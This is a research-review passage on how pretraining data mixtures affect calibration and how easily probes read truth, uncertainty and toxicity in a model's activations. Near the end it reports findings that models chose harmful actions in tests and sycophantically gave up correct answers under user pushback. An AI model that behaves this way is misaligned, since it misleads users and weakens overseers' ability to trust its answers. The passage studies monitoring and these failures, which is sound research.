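Pretraining experiments have found benefits from larger shares of synthetic text, at least for accuracy and loss. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and reports that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The best model trained on half synthetic text scored higher on benchmarks than one trained only on filtered web pages.

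These shares aren't comparable with the 20% limit that Du and colleagues suggest. In both pretraining studies, a language model rephrased existing web pages. The facts came from the pages rather than the model's memory, so even a fact mentioned only once can carry over into the rephrased text. Pythia, by contrast, generated its examples from what it had learned.

When web pages were rewritten as training data, the format they were rewritten into mattered more than the size of the rewriting model. Niklaus and colleagues turned pages into maths problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials. The maths version averaged 15.31 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.77 for DCLM, a strong collection of filtered web pages. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter rewriting model with a 27-billion-parameter one lowered the score to 14.76. They also found that diverse output was more useful than consistent formatting.

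Rewriting could still affect how a model represents its uncertainty. A rewriting model may drop a rare claim that it assigns low probability, or replace it with a more common one, which would remove some of the disagreement between documents. A table of facts also leaves little room for hedges like "I think". The rewritten corpus might therefore contain the same facts as the original but fewer signs of how certain the writers were. Benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether this happens.

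### Textbook-style data and Phi

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to replace much of the web text in pretraining data with cleaner, more instructive text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40% were synthetic, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code (some of it also synthetic) and 10% sources such as books and papers. The synthetic part includes exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, which other models generated from selected passages and then often revised.

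Some methods that make this text accurate also remove signs of doubt. The team collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions on which all the answers agreed, because these were too easy, and questions on which no answers agreed. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct and used it to choose which generated solutions to keep.

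Suppose a model gives one answer to a question in 60% of its attempts and other answers in the remaining 40%. After this selection, the corpus contains only the majority answer, so a new model that fits the corpus will be almost certain of it. If such answers are right 80% of the time, the new model is overconfident by about 20 percentage points on these questions. The procedure therefore selects questions on which the older model was unsure, then removes the differing answers that showed it was unsure. How much this affects Phi-4 is unknown, partly because a model may learn better reasoning from the solutions and reach the right answers more often.

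Repeating synthetic text is another reason to check calibration. Phi-4 was trained on its 290 billion synthetic tokens 13.8 times on average. In smaller tests, 12 passes over the synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than 4 passes plus additional web text. The team saw no overfitting, but based that conclusion on accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration requires a low loss on new text, and that loss can rise while the model's most likely answer, and so its accuracy, stays the same.

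Abdin and colleagues also trained two 13-billion-parameter models without original web pages, one only on synthetic text and one on equal parts synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the earlier Phi-3-medium, which trained on both web and synthetic text.

| Training text | Python programming (HumanEval) | Competition maths (MATH) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
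|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +12.1 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web pages | +13.3 | +8.1 | −7.7 |

The models trained on synthetic text got better at programming and maths but much worse at recalling facts. Phi-3-medium is an imperfect control because the new synthetic text also came from newer sources. A second set of tests, which changed only the mixture, supports the result. With 7-billion-parameter models, replacing rewritten pages with more synthetic text and original web pages raised the trivia score by 6.9 points over Phi-4's final mixture, and no other benchmark gained clearly from web text.

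According to the report, models trained only on synthetic text also hallucinated more, but the accompanying benchmark results don't show how confident the models were. A model that never read an obscure fact could guess with low confidence or be confident in a wrong answer, and only the second is a failure of calibration.

The released Phi-4 expresses doubt by refusing to answer, but it learned this after pretraining. The team generated fine-tuning examples and preference pairs that taught the model to decline questions it couldn't answer. During post-training, it attempted fewer and fewer of the SimpleQA questions, which it rarely gets right. It scores 3.0 on this test, compared with 5.4 for Qwen2.5-14B and 39.4 for GPT-4o.

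The score penalises this kind of caution. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model gets right and the percentage of attempted questions that it gets right. A model that attempts 100 questions and gets 6 right scores 6. If it learns to decline 90 of them and gets 2 of the remaining 10 right, its score falls to 3.6, although it now gives 8 wrong answers instead of 94. Abdin and colleagues therefore prefer the final model's behaviour, even though their base model scored higher. The final model still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name.

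The low factual scores and the refusals don't show whether textbook-style data makes a model's uncertainty easier or harder to detect. No published study appears to compare Phi's calibration with that of a model that differs only in its data, or to fit correctness probes to such a pair. Testing only the released model wouldn't be enough, because it went through two rounds of preference training, which can damage a base model's calibration.

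In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trained its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on heavily filtered or synthetic text. His reasons are that the models do poorly on SimpleQA but well on other benchmarks, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work on Phi, had moved to OpenAI. Goedecke writes that he has no inside knowledge, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data, so the models' errors can't serve as evidence about synthetic data.

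### Web pages chosen for their educational value

Developers can also make pretraining data more like textbooks by selecting existing web pages. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier rated as educational, with models pretrained on RefinedWeb, a broader collection of filtered pages. Unlike most work on data mixtures, it measures confidence as well as accuracy, so it is one of the few direct tests of whether pretraining text affects a doubt signal.

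At 240 million parameters, training on educational pages from FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb raised accuracy by 5.0 points on tasks where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.68 to −0.12, so confidence became nearly useless as a guide to accuracy.

If the result holds up, a developer who chose the corpus by accuracy would have picked the one with the worse uncertainty signal. But the correlation doesn't measure calibration as ECE does, since a model that is 30 points too confident everywhere can still have a correlation of 1. A correlation based on few scores can also swing widely by chance. The paper describes the trade-off as dependent on scale, so the figures for such a small model may not apply to larger ones. The two corpora also differ in ways other than educational value, such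 as how their developers removed duplicates.

The paper nevertheless advises developers who want well-calibrated models to prioritize the choice of pretraining data over later corrections. This comparison seems too weak to support that advice, particularly because recalibrating on a small labelled set takes much less compute than pretraining.

### Removing code, maths and forum posts

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of models for comparing corpora. It includes 1,050 models, pretrained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. At every size except the largest, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training. The corpora include well-known web collections, filtered versions of them, and the mixed corpus Dolma 1.7, with and without certain ingredients.

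In the repeated runs at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tasks. A 2-point difference between a single pair of models could therefore be due to chance alone.

Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, recording both accuracy and the average probability of the right answer. This average helps predict from small models which corpus will be best for larger ones, but it doesn't measure calibration. For example, one model might always give the right answer a probability of 60%, while another gives 99% to the right answer on 60% of questions and to a wrong answer on the rest. Both average about 60%, but the first model is always right and underconfident by 40 points, while the second is right 60% of the time and overconfident by 39 points.

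In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked larger models to rate how much psychological distress 1,198 Reddit posts expressed. Many overestimated distress compared with ratings by members of six online communities. To see whether this might begin in pretraining, the team compared five of the 1-billion-parameter models. One was trained on the full Dolma 1.7 corpus, and the others on versions that lacked code, maths and code, Reddit posts, or Flan, a collection of instructions with example answers.

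They scored each model with macro F1. For one label, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average over the three labels.

| Training corpus | Macro F1 | Rated "none" (%) | Rated "mild" (%) | Rated "moderate" or worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dolma 1.7 | 0.316 | 39.3 | 50.6 | 9.9 |
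| Without code | 0.145 | 95.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Without maths and code | 0.125 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Without Reddit | 0.187 | 1.2 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Without Flan | 0.262 | 14.4 | 84.3 | 0.2 |

Removing code lowered the score by 0.171, and removing both code and maths lowered it by 0.191. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the pretraining mixture affects how models represent and calibrate the severity scale, but the scores are too low to support much interpretation. The communities rated 23.0% of the posts "none", 37.3% "mild" and 39.7% "moderate" or worse. Picking one of these three labels at random would score about 0.33, slightly more than the model trained on the full corpus.

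The differences between the other models mostly reflect which label they repeat. Answering "none" every time gives a macro F1 of 0.125, exactly the score of the model without maths and code. Answering "mild" every time gives 0.181, close to the score of the model without Reddit. These scores therefore don't show that code matters more than forum posts for judging distress, because neither model was really distinguishing levels of distress.

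The format of the task may explain why code seemed to matter. The prompt for the larger models lists "none" as the first option and asks for the final answer in JSON, a notation that programmers use. If the small models got the same prompt, a model trained without code might have had trouble with the notation and defaulted to "none".

Even with better scores, the test wouldn't measure a model's uncertainty. F1 depends only on the labels a model predicts, so the score is the same whether the model gives its predicted label a probability of 51% or 99%. Aquilina and colleagues use the term miscalibration for models placing posts too high or too low on the severity scale. They also call the comparison a "probe" in the sense of an exploratory test, not a classifier applied to activations.

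### Adding code in controlled amounts

Removing code from a corpus also raises the share of everything else. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) addresses this with two series of experiments. In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with code replacing English web text in shares from 0% to 90%. In the second, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of English, plus added code that made up as much as half of the total. Other models trained on English alone, in amounts matching the totals in the second series. All the models had about 374 million parameters, and each mixture had five random seeds.

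Code helped with tasks with a formal structure. After fine-tuning, models with more code in pretraining were better at translating new kinds of sentences into logical notation. In multiple-choice arithmetic, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code when the total amount of pretraining data was fixed, and the effect was stronger for longer numbers. Code hurt performance on several tasks that require knowledge of language or the world, such as general-knowledge questions or working out what a speaker implies. This also happened when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English text can't be the whole explanation.

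The team measured task performance, so the results don't show how code affects uncertainty. If adding code makes a model less accurate on general-knowledge questions, the model should also become less confident on them to stay well calibrated. If its confidence stayed the same, the added code would have made it overconfident. The general-knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so comparing the probabilities the models assign to the options with their accuracy would show which happened. A correctness probe would need more care, because one tested on both arithmetic and general knowledge could score higher just by recognising the kind of question, as in the invented test on capitals and songs.

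The effect of an ingredient can also depend on the rest of the mixture. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of each corpus as ordinary Python and varied the proportions of programming instructions and synthetic puzzles in the rest. After the same fine-tuning, models trained with neither ingredient solved 16.5% of programming problems at least once in 20 attempts. The share was 19.5% with instructions only, 15.9% with puzzles only, and 22.6% when puzzles made up a quarter of the variable part. If the effect of code or synthetic text on calibration also depends on the rest of the mixture, a study that tests it in only one mixture could find an improvement, a decline or no change.

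## Model size, amount of text and training stage

Developers who change a data mixture often also change the model's size or the length of training. Either change can make a model's activations easier to read, so an experiment on training text has to rule out both as explanations. Wu and Wei (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families and looked for formulas that predict how well a probe will work. They didn't vary the pretraining text, and the probes discussed here detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model doubts its own answer.

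### Pairs of statements that differ in one answer

The truth dataset comes from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. Wu and Wei picked 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, for which a subject normally has only one right answer, and wrote a sentence template for each. Every subject appears in two statements, one true and one false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the Army with the Marine Corps, which is the right answer for someone else.

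A probe can't score well on such pairs by learning which subjects or sentence patterns go with false statements, because each appears equally often in true and false statements. Many public safety datasets lack this protection. On 14 of them, a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei also tested each probe on relations it hadn't seen in training. Some clues remain. In statements about given names, the right answer often repeats part of the subject, and a classifier that sees only the text scored 0.85.

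They compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the prompt, and has 3,584 weights for a 7-billion-parameter model. The other probe, CC++, is named after an Anthropic system for blocking harmful requests. It scores every token using the activations from all layers, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. It has 100,352 weights for the same model.

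### How error falls with size

With a million labelled statements, the probe error of models in one family follows a power law:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the error at one billion, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls as models grow. For CC++ on the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22. The formula gives an error of 0.098 (0.15 × 7<sup>−0.22</sup>) for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.084 for one with 14 billion. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large. The measured errors range from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, and all are within 0.012 of the fitted line.

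With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between guessing (0.5) and this floor:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$D$ is the number of labels, and $B$ is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. Its estimates are typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115. Still, it suggests that an experiment with 1,000 labels would mostly measure how quickly a probe learns, and much less how well the model encodes truth. The number of labels also affects which of the two probes does better. On Qwen2.5, the last-token probe does better with few labels, and CC++ overtakes it somewhere between 3,000 and 32,000 labels, depending on the model.

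### Differences between families

The same law fits the other four families, but with different slopes:

| | Qwen3.5 | Gemma-4 | Qwen2.5 | Olmo 3 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sizes tested | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest size ÷ smallest | 12 | 6.1 | 147 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Error multiplier per doubling, CC++ | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Error multiplier per doubling, last-token probe | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
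| Fitted CC++ error at 8 billion parameters | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.086 |

At 8 billion parameters, the fitted error for Olmo 3 is almost twice that for Qwen3.5. The content of Qwen's training text may not be the reason, because the families also differ in architecture, tokenizer, training recipe and amount of text. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Qwen 3, the generation before Qwen3.5, was trained on about six times as much text as Olmo 3. Most of these developers haven't published their corpora, so outsiders can't check how the texts differ.

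Size is hard to compare across architectures. One Gemma-4 model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for any token. Its last-token error is 0.071, while the trend line for ordinary Gemma-4 models gives 0.056 at 26 billion parameters and 0.131 at about 4 billion.

The slopes are uncertain when a family has few sizes. Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models and got multipliers from 0.67 to 1.06. A multiplier of 1.06 means the larger model was slightly harder to read. The figure of 0.89 for Olmo 3 comes from a single pair, so it could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 improve faster than Qwen2.5 over any comparable range of sizes, so those differences are probably real, whatever their cause.

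### Olmo 3 from early training to release

To see how readability changes within a single family, Wu and Wei tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 with the last-token probe and a million labels:

| Probe error | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (step 10,000 or 15,000) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1, pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2, mid-training | 0.105 | not tested |
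| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final assistant | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Between step 10,000 and the end of stage 1, the amount of text that the 7B model had been trained on grew about 140-fold, and the error fell by 47%. Stage 2 added less than 2% more text, but the error fell by another 30%, a drop that the amount of text can't plausibly explain.

The kind of text used in each stage might matter. Stage 1 was about three quarters general web pages. Based on the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list, stage 2 was only 27% web pages, with 20% code, 19% synthetic maths, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions and 5% academic documents. Stage 2 included 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages, while all of stage 1 had only 2.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The truth test draws on Wikidata, which covers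 many of the same facts, so stage 2 may simply have taught the model more of what the test asks about.

But several other things changed at the same point. Ettinger and colleagues call their stage 2 runs "annealing", which means that the learning rate falls towards zero. The 7B model also trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step (100 billion tokens over 47,684 steps), compared with about 4 million in stage 1. For the released 32B model, the team also averaged the parameters of two stage 2 runs, trained the result on long documents and averaged three late checkpoints. The first averaging alone raised MMLU accuracy by about a point. Any of these changes could have made truth easier to read.

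Ettinger and colleagues isolated the effect of the training text on accuracy. They continued training one copy of a model on 10 billion tokens of web text, and another on a mixture that replaced half of that text with multiple-choice questions written from Reddit threads. The copy trained on the mixture scored 58.8% on MMLU, and the other scored 55.6%. Fitting truth probes to such a pair would show whether the text also affects how well the probes can detect truth, but Wu and Wei tested only the main training run.

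The slight rise from 0.105 to 0.111 after the long-document stage is hard to interpret because about two thirds of that stage reused the stage 2 mixture and there is only one training run.

### Truth gets easier to read after post-training

Turning the base models into assistants lowered the error again, as the last row of the table shows. Nearly all of the reduction came from fine-tuning on example answers. With a million labels, the later preference training and reinforcement learning changed the error by no more than 0.002. Wu and Wei also found lower errors in the Qwen2.5 assistants, which had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of their base models with 100,000 labels. Two newer Qwen assistants with 27 billion parameters had slightly higher errors than expected, but the expected values were extrapolated from base models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

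Part of the gain may come from the chat format. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's chat message and read the activations at a formatting token after it. Ettinger and colleagues had removed chat formatting from their stage 2 data, so the Olmo 3 base models had little training on it, whereas assistants learn it in fine-tuning. The improvement in the 7B model was also larger with 1,000 labels (from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16) than with a million. One would expect this if fine-tuning mainly made an existing signal easier to find.

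Confidence, however, rose sharply during preference training in the pipeline that He, Cui and colleagues tracked. In Olmo 3, that stage hardly affected the truth probe when labels were plentiful. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that truth can stay readable inside a model while its stated or implied confidence gets worse.

### Why a truth probe is only a proxy for doubt

A truth probe's error can fall just because a model knows more. Imagine a model that recognises a share $k$ of the facts in the test. Its probe gives every known true statement a high score, every known false one a low score, and everything else the same middle score. The probe then ranks a true statement above a false one unless the model knows neither, in which case the two tie. Ties count as half, so the error is

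$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)^2$$

An error of 0.151 corresponds to knowing 45% of the facts, and 0.105 to knowing 54%. On this simplified account, the whole improvement in stage 2 could come from nine percentage points of extra knowledge, with no change in how readably the model stores each fact. The model's uncertainty would show up in the middle scores, but an AUROC for truth doesn't test whether those scores pick out the questions the model would get wrong.

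Another of Wu and Wei's datasets, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, provides a partial check. It includes only pairs in which the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant judged both statements correctly, so if the filter works, all the larger models should know these facts too. The error still fell by a factor of 0.75 with each doubling in size, which suggests that larger models also store known facts more readably. But only 71,708 pairs passed, about 12% of the truth dataset, and a model that answered "yes" 85% of the time regardless of the statement would pass about 13% of pairs by chance. If the team screened the whole dataset, the filter may have kept many facts that the small model didn't know.

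Measures more closely related to doubt seem to depend much less on model size, judging by the correctness probes of Cohen and colleagues and the calibration tests of Nakkiran and colleagues. Similarly, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that the size of the pretraining dataset had little consistent effect on the calibration of image classifiers, and that architecture seemed to matter more. This is weak evidence about language models, because image classifiers learn from labelled pictures, but it is another reason not to assume that whatever lowers the error of a truth probe also improves a model's signs of doubt.

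### When the output starts to use what a probe can read

A signal that a probe can read may not affect the output yet. In Qwen2.5, probes read truth most easily 64% to 80% of the way through the layers. Their error is 0.02 to 0.09 higher at the last layer, from which the model computes its output.

The last step of that computation also has to be learned. A model turns its final activations into scores with a table of weights that has one row per token. If $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ a token's row, the token's score is $h \cdot w$, and between two checkpoints it changes by

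$$\Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

A change in the output can therefore come from the activations, the table or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by combining activations from one checkpoint with the table from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 make "is" more likely than "are" when combined with the table from that step, but "are" more likely when combined with the finished model's table. The activations evidently encoded the plural subject before the model's own output reflected it. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, because nobody fitted the final table to this task.

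In Pythia, the table reorganises most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. The team also trained three models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, in the same order and from the same starting parameters, changing only the table's learning rate. With a higher rate, the output caught up with the activations sooner, but the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, and the tasks concern grammar, names and numbers. If doubt behaves in the same way, two briefly trained models could show different levels of confidence in their output despite training on identical text. This problem would most affect comparisons of corpora that rely on very small models, as some in DataDecide do.

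Later in Pythia-1.4B's training, a probe could more often find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the model prompts that assign tasks to six names, add some distracting words and then ask for one name's task. At step 1,000, the model got 330 of 400 prompts wrong, and a probe found the right task in 75 of those cases (23%, against 17% for guessing among the six). At the end of training, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe found the right task in 225 of those cases (83%).

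A probe can detect a model's errors even when the model hasn't lost the answer on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 equally often, and suppose that a model always gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of $Z - 2$. Option 1 scores −2 or −1, so the model always picks option 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activations could detect every one of these errors, but so could anyone who looked at option 1's score, because the information reached the output and was lost only in the final choice.

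They tested this by training one classifier on the final activations and another on the scores of the possible answers. At the end of training, neither did detectably better than the other on the model's errors. The test shows little, though, because the classifiers were tested on prompts with new wording and were right on only 14% and 18% of the errors, about the same as guessing.

The team also pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This lowered accuracy on all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training. Pushing towards the true answer instead corrected 239 of 298 errors at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end. The output evidently already responded to pushing at step 8,000, so much of the later benefit probably comes from the probe choosing the right answer more often. This explanation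 may not hold for larger models, because in Pythia-6.9B the share of errors corrected by pushing towards the true answer also grew, from 46% to 87%.

A probe's accuracy can level off while the model's activations keep changing. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from ones such as "She greeted the woman". Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. He therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring accuracy below 60%.

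He then fine-tuned the model on three corpora. Probe accuracy peaked at 74% or 75% each time, but noise tolerance differed. After training on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", 10 of the 16 layers were fragile, compared with 6 or 7 after training on ordinary prose. He used only five noise levels, and his reported averages match each fragile layer dropping from the highest level to the next one. The difference between the corpora is therefore three or four layers moving by one level.

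If the effect is real, text can change how robustly a model stores something without changing a probe's accuracy, so researchers who record only accuracy in a corpus experiment on doubt could miss the change. Measurements of noise tolerance can also mislead. Activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise disturbs them less and they look more robust than they are. Two models pretrained on different corpora could differ in activation size in the same way, so researchers would need to scale the noise to each model.

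## Choosing data to make doubt easier to read

Developers usually choose pretraining text for the abilities it gives a model. They could also choose it so that probes or users can tell more easily when the model is unsure. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this for uncertainty, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related one on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they added offensive forum posts to clean web text. The resulting base models wrote more toxic text, but probes detected toxicity slightly better and the team could suppress it much more easily.

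### Entanglement in a toy model

Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Three lines spread evenly in a plane are 60° apart, so each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20° of each other and the third stays 80° from both, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two's rises to 0.94. Making one feature easier to separate can therefore make others harder to tell apart.

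When $N$ features share $M$ dimensions, at least one of them must have an entanglement of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. The team tested how entanglement depends on training text with a tiny transformer that has four activations per token. Its text came from three generators, each cycling through the same four tokens in its own way. Each generator produces four distinct sequences, and each sequence counts as a feature, so 12 features share four dimensions and the theoretical minimum is 0.43.

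Features from the common generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from a rarer generator were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the team raised that generator's share of the text. So raising the share can make a rare feature about as easy to read as common ones, but the experiment doesn't show that raising it further would make the feature easier to read than the others.

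### Adding 4chan posts to clean web text

The team then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a mix of C4, a filtered web corpus, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training with two random seeds for each mixture.

To test how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers took 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not and fitted a linear probe to each of each model's 384 attention heads. Average accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points, so the gain is statistically significant but small. This interval seems to reflect variation among heads, not between training runs. The model trained on 4chan text also had more heads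 with unusually high accuracy, which matters more for the next step.

That step was steering, which pushes activations along a probe's direction while the model generates text. The team steered the 30 most accurate heads and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

| | Clean text only: toxicity | Clean text only: loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | With 10% 4chan: loss |
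|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was less toxic after weak steering than the clean model was after strong steering, and the weak steering did less damage. This large effect is the best reason to take the idea seriously. The effect peaked at 10% 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

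The total amount of text also grew, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, because the team added 4chan posts without removing anything. That could explain some of the improvement in the probes, since models often become easier to read as they train on more text. It's less likely to explain the steering result, which got worse above 10% 4chan data while the total kept growing. Adding the same number of posts from a politer forum would have shown whether the improvements came from the 4chan content or from the extra text.

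It is also unclear how these results are related. The team measured probe accuracy, but not entanglement, in the Olmo models, and compared the probes at 25% 4chan text even though steering worked best at 10%. A gain of about one point in average accuracy doesn't obviously explain a 20-point drop in toxicity.

### From toxicity to uncertainty

A case for choosing pretraining text to make uncertainty more readable needs four claims:

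1. The choice of text changes how easily a probe can separate a concept in a model's activations.
2. Uncertainty is a concept of that kind.
3. The improvement survives post-training.
4. Overseers can act on the clearer signal.

Besides the 4chan experiment, further evidence for the claim about separability comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into refusals, and in some runs marked harmful text with a special tag. They introduced this modified text from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, depending on the model. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text.

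The earlier the modified text was introduced, the better a linear probe on the final layer separated safe web text from unsafe. The effect was slight without the tags and larger with them, and it persisted after instruction tuning. But an earlier start also means more modified text in total. Sam and colleagues reply that their main results don't simply improve with the amount, since models often behaved most safely when the modified text was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. The probe result does improve with the amount, though, so the amount could still explain it.

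Whether timing or amount is responsible matters little for the claim about separability, since developers control both. A bigger limitation is that the tags and the probe's labels come from closely related safety ratings. The experiment shows that a corpus can teach a model a distinction developers have marked. It is weaker evidence that a corpus can sharpen an unmarked distinction, which matters here because nobody can mark a model's own uncertainty in advance.

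### Whether doubt resembles toxicity

Developers can search for more toxic text because toxicity is a property of the text itself. Uncertainty also depends on what a particular model will have learned, which no document records. Hedged posts would add examples of people expressing doubt, but Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese experiment suggests that a model may copy the hedging without connecting it to what it has learned.

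The analogy to the toy model also has a problem. Adding text helped there because the feature was rare, as toxic text is in C4. But uncertainty is common in any corpus, because a model can seldom predict the next token with certainty. If ordinary text already trains the network to represent uncertainty, adding more examples might change nothing.

A defender of the idea could reply that most of this uncertainty is about wording, while overseers care about facts. Uncertainty about facts may well be rare enough to be entangled with wording, topic or the popularity of a name. If so, we would expect correctness probes to fail to transfer between datasets, as Cohen and colleagues found. On this view, the best corpus would break those links by including well-documented and barely documented facts in every subject, so that the topic no longer predicts whether the model knows the answer. A model that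 tracked its familiarity with each fact separately from the topic would then have a lower loss.

This seems plausible to me as a hypothesis but has no direct support.

 

### What survives post-training

Most people use assistants that developers make from base models, rather than the base models themselves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the effects of pretraining text persist in the assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed only in what they said about AI. They then addressed each model as an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. The baseline model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. This rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate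 fell from 40% to 6%.

The team then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. The documents worked almost as well when they appeared only in a final billion tokens of training, so researchers studying uncertainty might be able to start from an existing base model. But each condition had only one training run, and the experiment measured choices between two options, not activations.

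*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) suggests that finer patterns don't last through post-training. Huang and Cai used 741 checkpoints to study how readily models abandon an answer when a user disagrees without giving evidence. Most models already did this before post-training, but the base model was little help in predicting which questions the finished model would give way on. After accounting for how models answered without pressure, using the checkpoint from preference training as a predictor removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error for six finished models. Using the base model removed at most 15%.

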